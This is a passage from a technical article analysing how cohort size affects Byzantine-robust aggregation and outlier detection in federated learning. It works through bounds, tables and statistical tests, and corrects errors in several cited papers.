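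The limit is 1/3 for one attacker among five clients, two among ten or ten among 50. It depends only on the share of attackers, so adding clients does not lower it if attackers remain at 20%. If the number of attackers stays at one, the limit falls from 1/3 with five clients to 1/8 with ten and 1/98 with 100. Measured as a distance, the unavoidable error falls from 0.58 standard deviations of the honest updates to 0.35 and then 0.10.

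Actual rules do worse than this minimum, by amounts that depend on the cohort. The table gives the range that must contain each rule's best possible κ. The range for the trimmed mean uses Allouah and colleagues' limit, and the ranges for Krum and for Multi-Krum when it keeps n − f updates use Bareilles and colleagues' limits.

| Attackers | Minimum for any rule | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | Krum |
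|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.33 | at most 2.7 | 1.3 to 4.4 | 1.0 to 7.8 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.33 | at most 2.7 | 1.3 to 4.4 | 1.0 to 7.8 |
| 10 of 50 | 0.33 | at most 2.7 | 1.3 to 4.4 | 1.5 to 7.8 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.13 | at most 0.84 | 0.50 to 2.6 | 0.80 to 6.6 |
| 1 of 100 | 0.010 | at most 0.062 | 0.041 to 1.3 | 0.98 to 5.9 |

Krum hardly benefits from a large cohort, even with a single attacker. It returns one client's update, and when honest updates split into two groups of nearly equal size, each is about a standard deviation away from the average. The trimmed mean averages the values left after trimming, so its guarantee improves more than fortyfold between the top and bottom rows. For Multi-Krum, the lower limit falls just as clearly but the upper limit does not, and the proofs don't establish where the actual value lies between them.

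Bareilles and colleagues derive the lower limit on Multi-Krum's guarantee from a case much like the five hospitals, in which the rule rejects the wrong client. One honest client sends −1, three send 0, and the attacker sends a value just below 1. The honest client at −1 is slightly farther from the three at 0 than the attacker is, so Multi-Krum rejects it and includes the attacker in the average. The result is about 0.25, whereas the honest clients' average is −0.25.

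Allouah and colleagues propose a remedy called nearest neighbor mixing. Before applying any rule, the server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbors, itself included. If the rule alone has a coefficient of κ, the combination's coefficient is at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). With one attacker among a hundred clients, mixing lowers the upper limit they prove for Krum's coefficient from 6.1 to 0.57. With one among five, the limit is 18 with mixing and 8 without it. These are only upper limits, so mixing doesn't necessarily do harm in a small cohort, but this proof gives no reason to expect a benefit there.

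The coefficient κ also appears in the bound on training error. If honest clients send exact gradients and the server uses an (f, κ)-robust rule, Allouah and colleagues prove that the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss, which would be zero at a perfect stopping point, is at most 4κG² plus a term inversely proportional to the number of rounds. G² is a cap on the variance of the honest clients' gradients, so it measures how much their data differs. More rounds don't reduce 4κG². If all the clients had identical data, G would be zero and even one attacker among five would do no lasting damage under this bound. The ratio effect therefore does the most harm in a small federation whose members' data differs a lot.

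### Noise and attackers in one formula

Robustness in the sense of κ leaves out the sample-noise effect, because it measures the distance to the average of the honest updates that arrived. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, measure the error against the whole population instead. In their setting, each of n clients holds m examples drawn from one common distribution, a share α of the clients is Byzantine, and the server combines gradients with a median or a trimmed mean. (They use the letters the other way round, with m for machines and n for examples.)

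They prove that, at least for strongly convex problems, where the loss is bowl-shaped, no algorithm can have an error that shrinks faster than

α/√m + 1/√(nm)

The trimmed mean achieves this rate, and the median's rate has an additional 1/m term. These expressions omit constant factors, logarithms and the dependence on the number of parameters, so they show how the error changes with n and m but not its size.

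The noise term, 1/√(nm), is the usual statistical error from having nm examples in total, and it shrinks as clients join. The attacker term, α/√m, doesn't depend on n. An honest client with m examples computes a gradient that is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√m, so an attacker can hide a bias of that size. If a share α of the clients all bias their gradients in the same direction by that amount, they shift the average by α/√m. Adding honest clients makes the server's estimate of the center more precise but leaves individual honest gradients just as scattered, so the bias an attacker can hide shrinks only with more data per client.

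With constants set to 1 and errors measured in units of 1/√m, the two kinds of growth look like this:

| Cohort size n | 20% attackers | One attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65 | 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65 |
| 25 | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11 |

With a fixed share of attackers, increasing the number of clients from five to a hundred roughly halves the error, entirely because there is less noise. If there is only one attacker at both sizes, the error falls to a sixth. Noise contributes more error than the attackers when the number of clients, n, is below 1/α², where α is the attackers' share. For 20% attackers, that means fewer than 25 clients. The true constants could move this threshold considerably, but the shape of the formula suggests that in a cohort of five, having few honest clients adds at least as much error as the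 attacker's large share.

The median's extra term, 1/m, is a bias that also doesn't depend on the number of clients. Yin and colleagues prove that the median achieves the best possible rate when each client has at least about as many examples as there are clients. The small federation is better off on this point, because five hospitals with 10,000 records each easily meet that condition, while ten thousand phones with a hundred examples each don't.

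A small cohort may also be better off when the total amount of data is fixed. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026), which also divides a robust classifier's error into an attacker term and a noise term, notes that spreading the same data over more workers can make robustness harder. In Yin and colleagues' formula, if attackers make up 20% of clients, splitting 50,000 examples among five clients gives an attacker term of 0.0020, while splitting them among 50 gives 0.0063. The term grows because each client's gradient is noisier, which makes malicious updates easier to hide. The noise term is 0.0045 in both cases. This comparison assumes a fixed share of attackers. With only one attacker among the 50 clients, the attacker term is 0.0006.

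All of this assumes that the clients' data comes from one distribution. If the data is heterogeneous, honest clients differ in ways that more examples don't remove, and an attacker can also hide in those differences.

### Guessing the number of attackers

Krum, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean all need a value for f, which the server has to guess. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, by Chen, Zhang and Huang, analyzes how much harm a wrong guess, written f̂, does.

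If the guess f̂ is lower than the true number of attackers f, a rule that is robust against f̂ attackers may have no finite κ against f of them, and training can diverge. The paper's example is the trimmed mean. If f̂ = 1 and two attackers both send a million, trimming removes only one of these values and the other stays in the average. The theorem shows only that some rules fail this way. The median does not use f̂, so it avoids this problem.

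If the guess is too high, the guarantee survives but becomes weaker. Any rule that is robust against f̂ attackers has, when only f are present,

κ ≥ f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

The reason is again that a rule that has to disregard any f̂ dissenting clients will also disregard them when they are honest. Chen and his co-authors show that Krum with nearest neighbor mixing comes within a factor of 84 of this limit. This establishes how the error grows with f̂, but for one attacker among five clients it guarantees only κ ≤ 28, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

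A server with five clients has three possible guesses, and the minimum κ for each is:

| Guess f̂ | No attacker | 1 attacker | 2 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 0 | can be unlimited | can be unlimited |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | can be unlimited |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |

The server must guess a whole number of attackers, so with five clients its guess goes from 20% of the cohort straight to 40%. If there is only one attacker, guarding against two triples the minimum κ. A server with a hundred clients that expects 20 attackers can guard against 25, which raises the minimum only from 0.33 to 0.45. In either cohort, the guarantee no longer holds if there is even one more attacker than the server guessed, but the larger cohort can add a safety margin with a much smaller increase in κ. With three clients, the server can guard against either no attackers or one, which is a third of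 the cohort.

Most federations are probably not under attack in most rounds, so the column without attackers matters. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) proves that the worst-case error without attackers necessarily increases with the number of attackers a rule can tolerate, f̂, and that the speed of training has a similar limit. The minimum coefficient κ is f̂/(n − f̂), which the trimmed mean attains exactly. For a rule that guards against one attacker, this minimum falls from 0.25 with five clients to 0.010 with a hundred. The median always guards against just under half the cohort, so its coefficient rises from 0.67 with five clients to 0.96 with a hundred.

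Krum also discards a larger share of the updates in a large cohort. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) notes that without attackers Krum can progress at 1/n of the speed of plain averaging, because it uses only one update per round, whereas a rule that used all n − f presumably honest updates would reach (n − f)/n. For f = 1, these speeds are 20% and 80% of plain averaging with five clients, and 1% and 99% with a hundred.

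Chen and colleagues tested the effect of wrong guesses about the number of attackers by dividing CIFAR-10 among 16 clients and training with a trimmed mean. Each increase of one in the guess covered another 6% of the cohort. When four clients sent random noise, a guess of three left accuracy between 11% and 26%, depending on how unevenly the classes were spread, while the correct guess of four gave 55% to 76%. A guess of seven lowered accuracy from there by less than 2 points when the classes were fairly evenly spread, and by 11 points when they were very uneven. With very uneven classes and no attackers, a guess of two lowered accuracy by 13 points compared with plain averaging, and a guess of seven lowered it by 22. In a small federation of dissimilar clients, overestimating the number of attackers can thus reduce accuracy considerably, though it is still safer than underestimating by one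 when the attack is real.

### Why these bounds don't give detection rates

A bound on the error of the combined update doesn't determine how many attackers a server catches or how many honest clients it wrongly flags. In the five-client argument for κ ≥ 1/3, the attacker sends the same 0 as three honest clients, so no detector could distinguish it from them. The damage comes entirely from ignoring the honest client that sent 1. An attacker that sent the exact honest average would be just as undetectable but would do no harm.

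The bounds also describe the worst possible arrangement of updates, which a real attack may not come near. If the defense assumes four attackers among 16 clients, the minimum κ is 0.50 with four attackers and 0.33 with none. Yet with very uneven classes, Chen and colleagues' model reached 55% accuracy under attack and 48% without one. This is likely because the trimming removed the attackers' extreme random values in place of some honest ones.

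The proofs also take f, the number of malicious clients in the round, as given, but it varies by chance when a federation samples its clients. The proofs allow for any honest updates and any attack, so they assign no probability to either. Detection and false-alarm rates are probabilities, so calculating them requires an explicit assumption about how honest updates are spread and how far the attacker's update is from them.

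## Small-sample statistics of catching an outlier

Calculating detection and false-alarm rates requires a model of how honest clients behave. The simplest model gives each client a single score, such as the distance of its update from a reference, and treats honest scores as independent draws from one normal distribution. Real updates are less regular, so the calculations below are idealized, and most of them overstate how well the defense works. But they let us vary the cohort size while holding everything else fixed.

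### The three-sigma rule

A common rule for cleaning data flags any value more than three standard deviations (3σ) from the mean. About 99.7% of a normal distribution lies within three standard deviations of the mean, so the rule seldom flags an ordinary value. In *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2026), Han, Wu and colleagues adapted the rule for federated learning in a defense named CustodianFL.

CustodianFL works in two stages. The server first compares each client's model with the previous shared model and with the same client's previous model, using the cosine of the angle between them. If any cosine falls below a threshold, for which 0.5 worked well in the tests, the server goes on to score each client by the distance ℓ_i between its model and the previous shared model. It removes client i if

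ℓ_i > μ + λσ

where μ is the mean of the n scores and σ is their standard deviation, calculated with a divisor of n − 1. Clients with unusually low scores stay in.

Han and colleagues call this the 3σ rule, but they set λ to 0.5 by default and to 2 against attackers who train on wrong labels. With λ = 3, the server could never have removed any of the ten clients in their default test setup.

The reason is that an attacker's own score is part of the mean and the standard deviation. If n − 1 clients score 0 and one scores D, the mean is D/n and the standard deviation is D/√n. The outlier lies D(n − 1)/n above the mean, so its z-score, the number of standard deviations between it and the mean, is

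z = (n − 1)/√n

If n − 1 clients send the same value and an attacker sends one that is larger by D, the attacker's value lies D(n − 1)/n above the mean, and the sample standard deviation is D/√n. Dividing the first by the second cancels D and gives a z-score of (n − 1)/√n, so a more extreme attack doesn't raise the z-score. Shiffler showed that this is the maximum z-score for the largest value in any data set of size n.

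| Cohort size n | Highest possible z-score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 2.85 |
| 11 | 3.02 |
| 50 | 6.93 |
| 100 | 9.90 |

A plain three-sigma rule therefore never flags a client in a cohort of ten or fewer, and a four-sigma rule needs at least 18 clients. In the earlier example with updates of −99, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, the malicious value is 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. If the attacker sends −1,999 instead, the malicious value is still 1.79 standard deviations away.

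A server can get around the ceiling by lowering its cutoff. If all clients are honest and their scores are normally distributed, a cutoff of 1.67 flags each client 1% of the time in a cohort of five. The corresponding cutoff is 2.04 with ten clients and 2.27 with 50. A fixed cutoff λ therefore gives a different false-alarm rate at each cohort size. With λ = 2, the rate is about 2.3% in a very large cohort and 1.2% with ten clients, and with five clients the rule can't flag any client.

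CustodianFL's default of λ = 0.5 has the opposite problem, because it removes too many honest clients. About 31% of normally distributed scores exceed μ + 0.5σ, so the server would remove about three clients from an honest cohort of ten. Han and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate for normal scores is at most e^(−λ²/2)/(λ√(2π)), assuming μ and σ are known. This bound is 0.15% for λ = 3 but 70% for λ = 0.5. In rounds without an attack, CustodianFL relies on the cosine check to keep the server from reaching the removal stage.

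### Masking and swamping

Several attackers can hide each other. If f attackers all score D and the other clients score 0, each attacker's z-score is

z = √((n − f)/f)

when the standard deviation has a divisor of n. (A divisor of n − 1 lowers it slightly.) The result depends only on the attackers' share of the cohort. It is 3 if they make up 10% of the clients, 2 at 20% and 1.22 at 40%. A three-sigma rule can't flag a group of identical attackers that makes up 10% or more of the cohort, whether there are ten clients or ten thousand. This is purely a ratio effect.

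It also helps explain why a λ as low as 0.5 gave the best results in Han and colleagues' tests, which tried six values from 0.5 to 3 with four malicious clients among ten. If the four malicious clients all score D and the honest clients score close to 0, the mean is 0.40D and the standard deviation is 0.52D. The cutoff is then 0.66D for λ = 0.5 and 0.92D for λ = 1, both low enough to catch all four. For λ = 1.5 it is 1.17D, which is above every score, so the server removes nobody. When the attackers in the tests sent random weights, λ = 0.5 removed every malicious model and no honest ones. A strong attack by 40% of the clients prevents false alarms by raising the cutoff far above the honest scores, but a weak attack doesn't have this effect.

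Outliers can distort a test so much that it finds none of them, a problem statisticians call masking. *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test*, a software manual page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that masking can occur when a test looks for fewer outliers than there are. Swamping is the reverse error, in which a test looks for too many outliers and flags ordinary values along with the real ones. Multi-Krum does something similar when f is set higher than the number of attackers and it rejects honest clients to fill the quota.

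The ten clients from the Multi-Krum example illustrate masking. Eight honest clients send values from 0.7 to 1.3 with an average of 1, and two attackers both send 3.0. Grubbs' test, a standard test for a single outlier, compares the largest z-score with a critical value that depends on n. With all ten clients, each attacker's z-score is 1.86, below the critical value of 2.29 for a 5% error rate, so the test flags neither. If one attacker leaves, the other's z-score rises to 2.57, above the critical value of 2.22 for nine clients. The remaining attacker still sends 3.0, but the standard deviation is smaller without the second attacker's value.

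For data that may contain several outliers, NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* recommends other methods, including the generalized extreme Studentized deviate (ESD) test. The user sets a maximum number of outliers, r. The test removes the value with the largest z-score, recalculates the z-scores, and repeats until it has removed r values. It then finds the last step at which the largest z-score exceeded its critical value and classifies every value removed up to that point as an outlier. With r = 2, it finds both attackers among the ten clients, because the z-score of 2.57 at the second step exceeds its critical value, even though the 1.86 at the first step does not.

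The difference can matter in larger samples too. In a data set of 54 values from NIST's *Generalized ESD Test for Outliers*, the largest z-score is 3.118, just below the critical value of 3.158, so a single-outlier test would find no outliers. The generalized test continues and finds three, because the z-score at the third step exceeds its critical value. According to simulations that NIST cites, the formula for the critical values is very accurate from 25 observations and reasonably accurate from 15. Many cross-silo federations have fewer clients than that.

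### What the median repairs

Another remedy is to replace the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), because a few extreme values can't move either of these far. The MAD is the median of the values' distances from their median. In a large normal sample, multiplying the MAD by 1.48 gives about the standard deviation. A common rule flags values that are more than 3.5 times this rescaled MAD from the median.

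For the updates −99, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, the median is 0.9 and the MAD is 0.2. The malicious update is 337 rescaled MADs from the median, while the honest ones are all within about one. In the example with ten clients, both attackers are 6.6 rescaled MADs away, so they no longer mask each other. The ceiling on z-scores does not apply to this measure as long as the attackers are a minority.

Attackers can still distort the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD). If 20% of a large cohort sends values far out on one side, the median moves toward them by 0.32 honest standard deviations, and the rescaled MAD overstates the honest spread by 38%. A rule that flags values more than 3.5 rescaled MADs from the median then misses attackers who stay within about 5.2 honest standard deviations of the honest average. Adding clients doesn't remove this bias if the share of attackers stays the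 same.

The MAD also measures spread unreliably in a small cohort. If five honest clients send 0.80, 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.20, the MAD is only 0.01 because three of the values happen to be very close together. The clients at 0.80 and 1.20 are then 14 and 13 rescaled units from the median, so the server flags both. Yet the ordinary standard deviation of the five values is 0.14, and neither client is more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. The median and MAD protect against masking, but here they cause two false alarms.

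*TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent federated defense that uses these statistics. The server reduces each update to a short list of summary figures, such as its length and each layer's share of that length, and scores the client by how far its list is from the median list. It flags scores above the median plus λ times the MAD, with λ usually between 2 and 3. TinyGuard doesn't rescale the MAD, so for normally distributed scores, λ = 2.5 corresponds to only 1.7 standard deviations. In a large cohort of honest clients, this cutoff would flag 4.6% of them, or about two of 50 per round. *TinyGuard* nevertheless reports performance identical to FedAvg's when nobody attacks. Its tests used 50 to 150 clients, so they don't show how the MAD behaves with five.

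### How much a few peers reveal

Setting masking aside makes it possible to measure the sample-noise effect on its own. Suppose that the server tests one client against the other n − 1, all of whom are honest, and that honest scores are normal with standard deviation σ. The server doesn't know the true mean or spread, so it uses the peers' mean x̄ and standard deviation s:

t = (x − x̄) / (s · √(1 + 1/(n − 1)))

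If the server leaves the client out of the mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the client's own update can't distort them to hide itself, so t has no upper bound. For an honest client, t follows Student's t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution because s is uncertain. The server flags the client if t exceeds a threshold that an honest client would exceed 1% of the time.

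The table shows how often this test catches a malicious client whose score varies randomly in the same way as an honest client's but is 4σ higher on average. The "spread known" column shows the detection rate if the server had the true σ and needed to estimate only the mean.

| Cohort size n | Cutoff, in peers' standard deviations | 4σ shift detected | 4σ shift detected, spread known | Shift detected 90% of the time |
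|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.1 | 40% | 89% | 7.7σ |
| 10 | 3.1 | 79% | 93% | 4.6σ |
| 20 | 2.6 | 90% | 94% | 4.0σ |
| 50 | 2.4 | 94% | 95% | 3.8σ |

With five clients, the server misses the attacker more than half the time, even though the false-alarm rate is 1% in every row. Each row has one attacker, whose update is excluded from the estimate of what is normal, so the drop in detection comes entirely from having fewer honest clients.

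Detection suffers with few clients mostly because the server estimates the spread poorly. The standard deviation of four values is typically off by about 40%, compared with 10% for 49 values. To keep false alarms at 1%, the server therefore needs a cutoff of 5.1 peer standard deviations with five clients, compared with 2.4 with 50. If it knew the spread from another source, it would catch the attacker 89% of the time even with five clients, so uncertainty about the mean lowers the detection rate comparatively little. Going from five clients to ten raises the detection rate by 39 percentage points, while going from 20 to 50 raises it by only 4.

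The table's 94% detection rate for a cohort of 50 doesn't apply if 20% of the clients are malicious. The cohort would then contain ten attackers, each with nine accomplices among its peers. If all ten send the same value 4σ from the honest average, each has a t of about 1.8, below the cutoff of 2.4. However large the shift, t never exceeds about 2.1. Masking therefore cancels the benefit of having more honest peers unless the server also uses a robust estimate of the mean and spread.

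### Finding a direction in many dimensions

DnC and similar spectral methods search the full updates for a direction along which they vary unusually. With few clients, noise alone makes some directions look important. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, gives a formula for how strong a real pattern has to be. In his model, each of n observations has independent noise of variance σ² in each of d coordinates, plus extra variation of variance v² along one direction. As n and d both grow without limit in a fixed ratio, the direction of greatest variation in the sample is related to the true one only if

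v² ≥ σ²√(d/n)

Below this threshold, the calculated direction is essentially random, and above it, agreement with the true direction increases gradually from zero. *Sparse PCA* (2024) gives the same result for σ = 1, where the total variance along the direction must exceed 1 + √(d/n), and calls it the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition.

If a share ε of the clients adds the same shift of length δ to their updates, they create extra variance of ε(1 − ε)δ² along that shift. Substituting this for v² gives

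δ² ≥ σ²√(d/n) / (ε(1 − ε))

With a fixed share of attackers, the squared shift at which the attack becomes visible is proportional to 1/√n. It is 3.2 times as large with ten clients as with a hundred, and the shift itself is 1.8 times as long. For the 10,000 sampled parameters that Shejwalkar used in DnC and 20% attackers, the thresholds are:

| Cohort size n | Number of attackers | Smallest visible shift |
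|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 16.7σ |
| 10 | 2 | 14.1σ |
| 50 | 10 | 9.4σ |
| 100 | 20 | 7.9σ |

These shifts are large compared with the noise in a single parameter but small compared with the length of the noise in a whole update, which is about σ√d, or 100σ. An attacker can hide a shift of up to that length from rules that compare overall distances, as in the Multi-Krum example, so a spectral method has an advantage in this model even with ten clients.

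With only one attacker in either cohort, the result reverses, as in the earlier DnC calculation. The attacker's smallest detectable shift is 18.7σ among ten clients and 31.8σ among a hundred, but shifts of these sizes move the plain average by 1.9σ with ten clients and only 0.3σ with a hundred.

The formula is only a rough guide for ten clients, because it describes the limit as both n and d become infinite. Nadler shows that no sharp threshold exists for a finite sample. As the noise grows, the largest random pattern becomes more likely to exceed the real one, and when it does, the calculated direction can suddenly become unrelated to the true one. With ten clients, the server may therefore find an attack in one round and miss an equally strong one in the next. The threshold also assumes equal noise in every parameter. Nadler's extension to unequal noise implies that if the noise variances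 have a standard deviation equal to their mean, the required signal variance is about 41% higher when d is much larger than n.

Mishra (2025), in *Spectral Sentinel*, bases a detector on the Marchenko–Pastur law, a related result for infinitely large samples. It describes how the variance of pure noise is distributed across its principal directions. The server compares the variances it observes with this distribution and looks for clients to remove if the overall fit is poor or too many variances exceed the upper limit. Ten updates have at most ten nonzero variances, too few to trace a distribution. Mishra also writes the law with the ratio n/d, whereas Nadler uses d/n for the same type of matrix. With ten clients and a million parameters, the printed formula gives an upper limit of about σ², but the correct limit is about 100,000σ².

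Mishra claims that honest updates follow the law even when clients' data is extremely heterogeneous, and gives a proof sketch that assumes only limited variance in each parameter. The law, however, requires all the entries to be independent with equal variance. A group of hospitals with similar unusual patients breaks that condition because their updates share a direction, as coordinated attackers' updates do.

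### False alarms per client and per round

Small cohorts have one statistical advantage, in that fewer of their rounds produce false alarms. At a fixed false-alarm rate per client, the chance that the server wrongly flags at least one client grows with the number of clients it tests. If the rate is 1% and the tests are independent, that chance in a round of n honest clients is 1 − 0.99^n, or about 5% with five clients and 63% with a hundred.

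The expected number of false alarms is n times the false-alarm rate per client, even if the tests aren't independent. Pearson and Chandra Sekar use this relation to calibrate a rule for rejecting observations. A rule that wrongly rejects an average of 0.1 observations per sample will reject about one valid observation in every ten samples. A server that tests a hundred clients at a false-alarm rate of 1% will wrongly flag an average of one honest client per round.

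Removing an honest client does more harm in a small cohort, because it discards 20% of a cohort of five but only 1% of a cohort of a hundred. If each honest client has a 1% chance of being removed, both cohorts lose an average of 1% of their honest updates. The larger cohort loses about one client in a typical round. The smaller one usually loses none, but in about one round in 20 it loses a client, perhaps the only one with a certain kind of patient.

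A server may prefer to limit the chance of any false alarm in a round to 5%. It can do so with the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of clients and uses the result as the false-alarm rate for each test. The correction works even if the tests depend on each other. The last column of the table shows the t-test above with this correction, again with a single attacker and honest peers.

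| Cohort size n | Chance of a false alarm per round, at 1% per client | Share of cohort lost per false alarm | 4σ shift detected, at most 5% false alarms per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 67% |
| 50 | 39% | 2% | 75% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 72% |

The stricter cutoff removes part of the large cohort's advantage. Detection stops improving after about 50 clients, because extra peers barely improve the estimate of a normal update while each additional test requires a stricter cutoff. Even so, this attacker is far more likely to be caught among 100 clients than among five.

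Whether to accept more false alarms depends on how much damage a missed attacker does. Guttman and Smith (1969), in *Investigation of Rules for Dealing With Outliers in Small Samples*, judge a rule by how much it reduces the mean squared error of the estimated average when one observation is biased. If one client is biased by 4σ, always removing it would reduce this error by 70% in a cohort of five and by 13% in a cohort of a hundred. Removing an honest client at random increases the error by 25% and 1%, respectively. Both mistakes do more damage in the small cohort, which also has less evidence for telling an attacker from an honest client.

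### When honest clients differ or resemble one another

All the rates above assume that honest scores come from one normal distribution. NIST warns that an outlier test on other data may detect non-normality instead of real outliers. It also advises against deleting an outlying value without careful consideration if there is no reason to think it is an error. Both warnings apply to honest clients with unusual data, such as the children's hospital.

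The three-sigma rule uses the distribution of individual clients' scores, which adding clients doesn't change. Han and colleagues argue that the central limit theorem makes local models approximately normal even with heterogeneous data, especially with at least 30 clients. But the theorem applies to sums and averages of many values, so adding clients only makes the average score more nearly normal. If 10% of hospitals treat an unusual group of patients, those hospitals' scores remain unusual in a cohort of any size.

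The proof of their false-alarm bound instead applies the theorem to the many parameters in each model. This is more plausible, but it requires the parameters to vary largely independently, and in practice a network's parameters tend to change together. For a small image network, CustodianFL examines a layer with 7,936 parameters. If these were independent and had equal variance, honest distances would differ from one another by less than 1%. If the variation came from only ten independent patterns, the distances would vary by about 23%, and their distribution would be skewed. Han and colleagues' experiments, with as few as ten clients, support the rule under the attacks they tried, but a λ that works on one network may not suit another.

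The t-test has a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, but it flags a client 4σ from ordinary peers 40% of the time with five clients and 94% with 50, whether that client is honest or malicious. Adding clients can therefore make the server more likely to exclude an honest outlier. But if five of the 50 clients are honest and 4σ from the rest in the same direction, they mask one another by widening the estimated spread, and the server flags each of them only about half the time.

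Mahdavi and colleagues tested TinyGuard with 50 clients, 20% of which reversed their updates. As they made the clients' data more uneven, detection precision (normally the share of flagged clients that are malicious) rose from 0.80 to 0.81. They interpret this as evidence that heterogeneity makes attackers easier to distinguish, but a difference that small is weak evidence, and precision doesn't measure how many attackers the server missed. The model's accuracy fell from 67.8% to 30.6% over the same range, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning from such uneven data.

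Similarity among honest clients can also cause false alarms. Suppose a server compares one hospital's update with those of four others, two from each of two hospital chains. Hospitals in the same chain send nearly identical updates because they share software and patients, so the server has two independent observations but treats them as four. If the fifth hospital is honest, it would be falsely flagged about 9% of the time instead of 1%, because when the two chains happen to agree, the normal spread looks much smaller than it is.

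Errors can also repeat, since a client with unusual data is unusual in every round. Combining scores from many rounds would average out random variation but make this persistent difference stand out more.

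## Drawing a cohort from a larger federation, and what a larger one costs

The detection rates so far assume a fixed number of attackers in the cohort. When the server samples its clients, that number changes from round to round, and attackers can form a majority by chance. Larger cohorts make this rarer, but they take more resources to run.

### Counting the attackers in a random draw

Suppose a federation has N clients, of which F are malicious, and the server draws n different clients at random. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, there are C(N, n) possible cohorts. A cohort with exactly i attackers combines i of the F malicious clients with n − i of the N − F honest ones, so

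P(f = i) = C(F, i) · C(N − F, n − i) / C(N, n)

The number of attackers in the cohort follows a hypergeometric distribution. Each of the n places goes to an attacker with probability q = F/N, so the count for a single place, which is 0 or 1, has variance q(1 − q). In a very large federation the draws are nearly independent, so the variance of the total count is about nq(1 − q). Dividing the count by n to get the attackers' share divides the variance by n², which leaves q(1 − q)/n. In a smaller federation, each attacker drawn leaves fewer for the remaining places, which multiplies the variance by (N − n)/(N − 1), a factor that falls to zero when every client takes part.

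The table applies this to a large federation with 20% attackers. The third column gives the chance that attackers fill at least half the cohort, which no rule that only compares updates can tolerate. The fourth gives the chance that the cohort fails to meet the stricter condition in Krum's original proof, n ≥ 2f + 3.

| Cohort size n | Standard deviation of attackers' share | Attackers fill at least half | Krum's condition fails | At least half, at least once in 100 rounds |
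|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 points | 5.8% | 26% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 13 points | 3.3% | 12% | 96% |
| 20 | 9 points | 0.3% | 1.0% | 23% |
| 50 | 6 points | 0.0002% | 0.0008% | 0.02% |

If P is the chance that a single round has no honest majority, and the server draws a fresh cohort each round, the chance of at least one such round in 100 is 1 − (1 − P)^100. With ten clients per round, an average of about three rounds in 100 have no honest majority, and the chance of avoiding them all is only 4%. With 20 clients, the average falls to 0.26 rounds and the chance of avoiding them all rises to 77%.

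Small federations are safer than the table suggests. If 10 of 50 clients are malicious and the server draws a cohort of ten, attackers make up at least half of it in 1.8% of rounds instead of the table's 3.3%. If 4 of 20 are malicious, a cohort of ten can never contain five attackers.

Sampling also causes problems in rounds with an honest majority, because rules such as Multi-Krum need a value for f. A server that draws ten clients from the large federation gets two attackers on average, but three or more in 32% of rounds. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defenses, avoided this problem by giving Multi-Krum the true number of attackers in every round. In its CIFAR-10 tests, 10 of 100 clients were malicious and the server drew ten per round. A real server that always set f = 1 would have set it too high in 33% of rounds and too low in 26%.

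Multi-Krum was the best detector in those CIFAR-10 tests, with a detection rate of 82% to 85% depending on the attack. In the benchmark's tests on handwritten characters, its false-alarm rate was 0.0% in rounds without attackers, but this follows from the setup, because a server given f = 0 rejects nobody.

### Bounding the chance of a malicious majority

Proofs usually replace the exact sum with a simpler upper limit called a Chernoff bound. If fewer than half of the enrolled clients are malicious,

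P(f ≥ n/2) ≤ (4q(1 − q))^(n/2)

The expression in parentheses is below 1, so the limit shrinks exponentially as the cohort grows. With 20% attackers, the limit is 10.7% for 10 clients and 1.2% for 20, three to five times the exact probability.

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *DROP*, use this bound to argue that a defense should keep a record of clients' behavior over many rounds. However, their equation 6 has it the wrong way round:

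P(f ≥ n/2) ≥ 1 − (4q(1 − q))^(n/2)

The formula as printed implies that the probability of a malicious majority approaches 1 as the cohort grows, but the paper's next sentence correctly says that it falls exponentially. The Chernoff expression is an upper bound on the chance that attackers reach half the cohort, and the paper mistakenly applies it to the chance that they stay below half.

Their example is a federation of 100 clients, 40 of them malicious, from which the server draws 20. The printed formula gives 0.34, and they conclude that attackers will hold a majority in about a third of rounds. The corrected bound only caps the chance of at least ten attackers at 66%. The exact hypergeometric probability is 22.1% for at least ten attackers and 10.2% for a strict majority of 11 or more. For a cohort of 50 from the same federation, the printed formula would give a minimum of 64%, but attackers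 fill at least half the cohort in only 3.3% of rounds.

The argument for keeping records holds even after the correction, because one round in ten is still frequent. Syros and colleagues also criticize tests that keep the number of attackers the same in every round. They cite an evaluation of FLIP, a defense that trains clients to resist backdoors, in which every cohort had exactly four attackers and six honest clients. If the server had drawn ten clients at random from a large federation with 40% attackers, attackers would have made up at least half the cohort in 37% of rounds.

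### How large a cohort has to be

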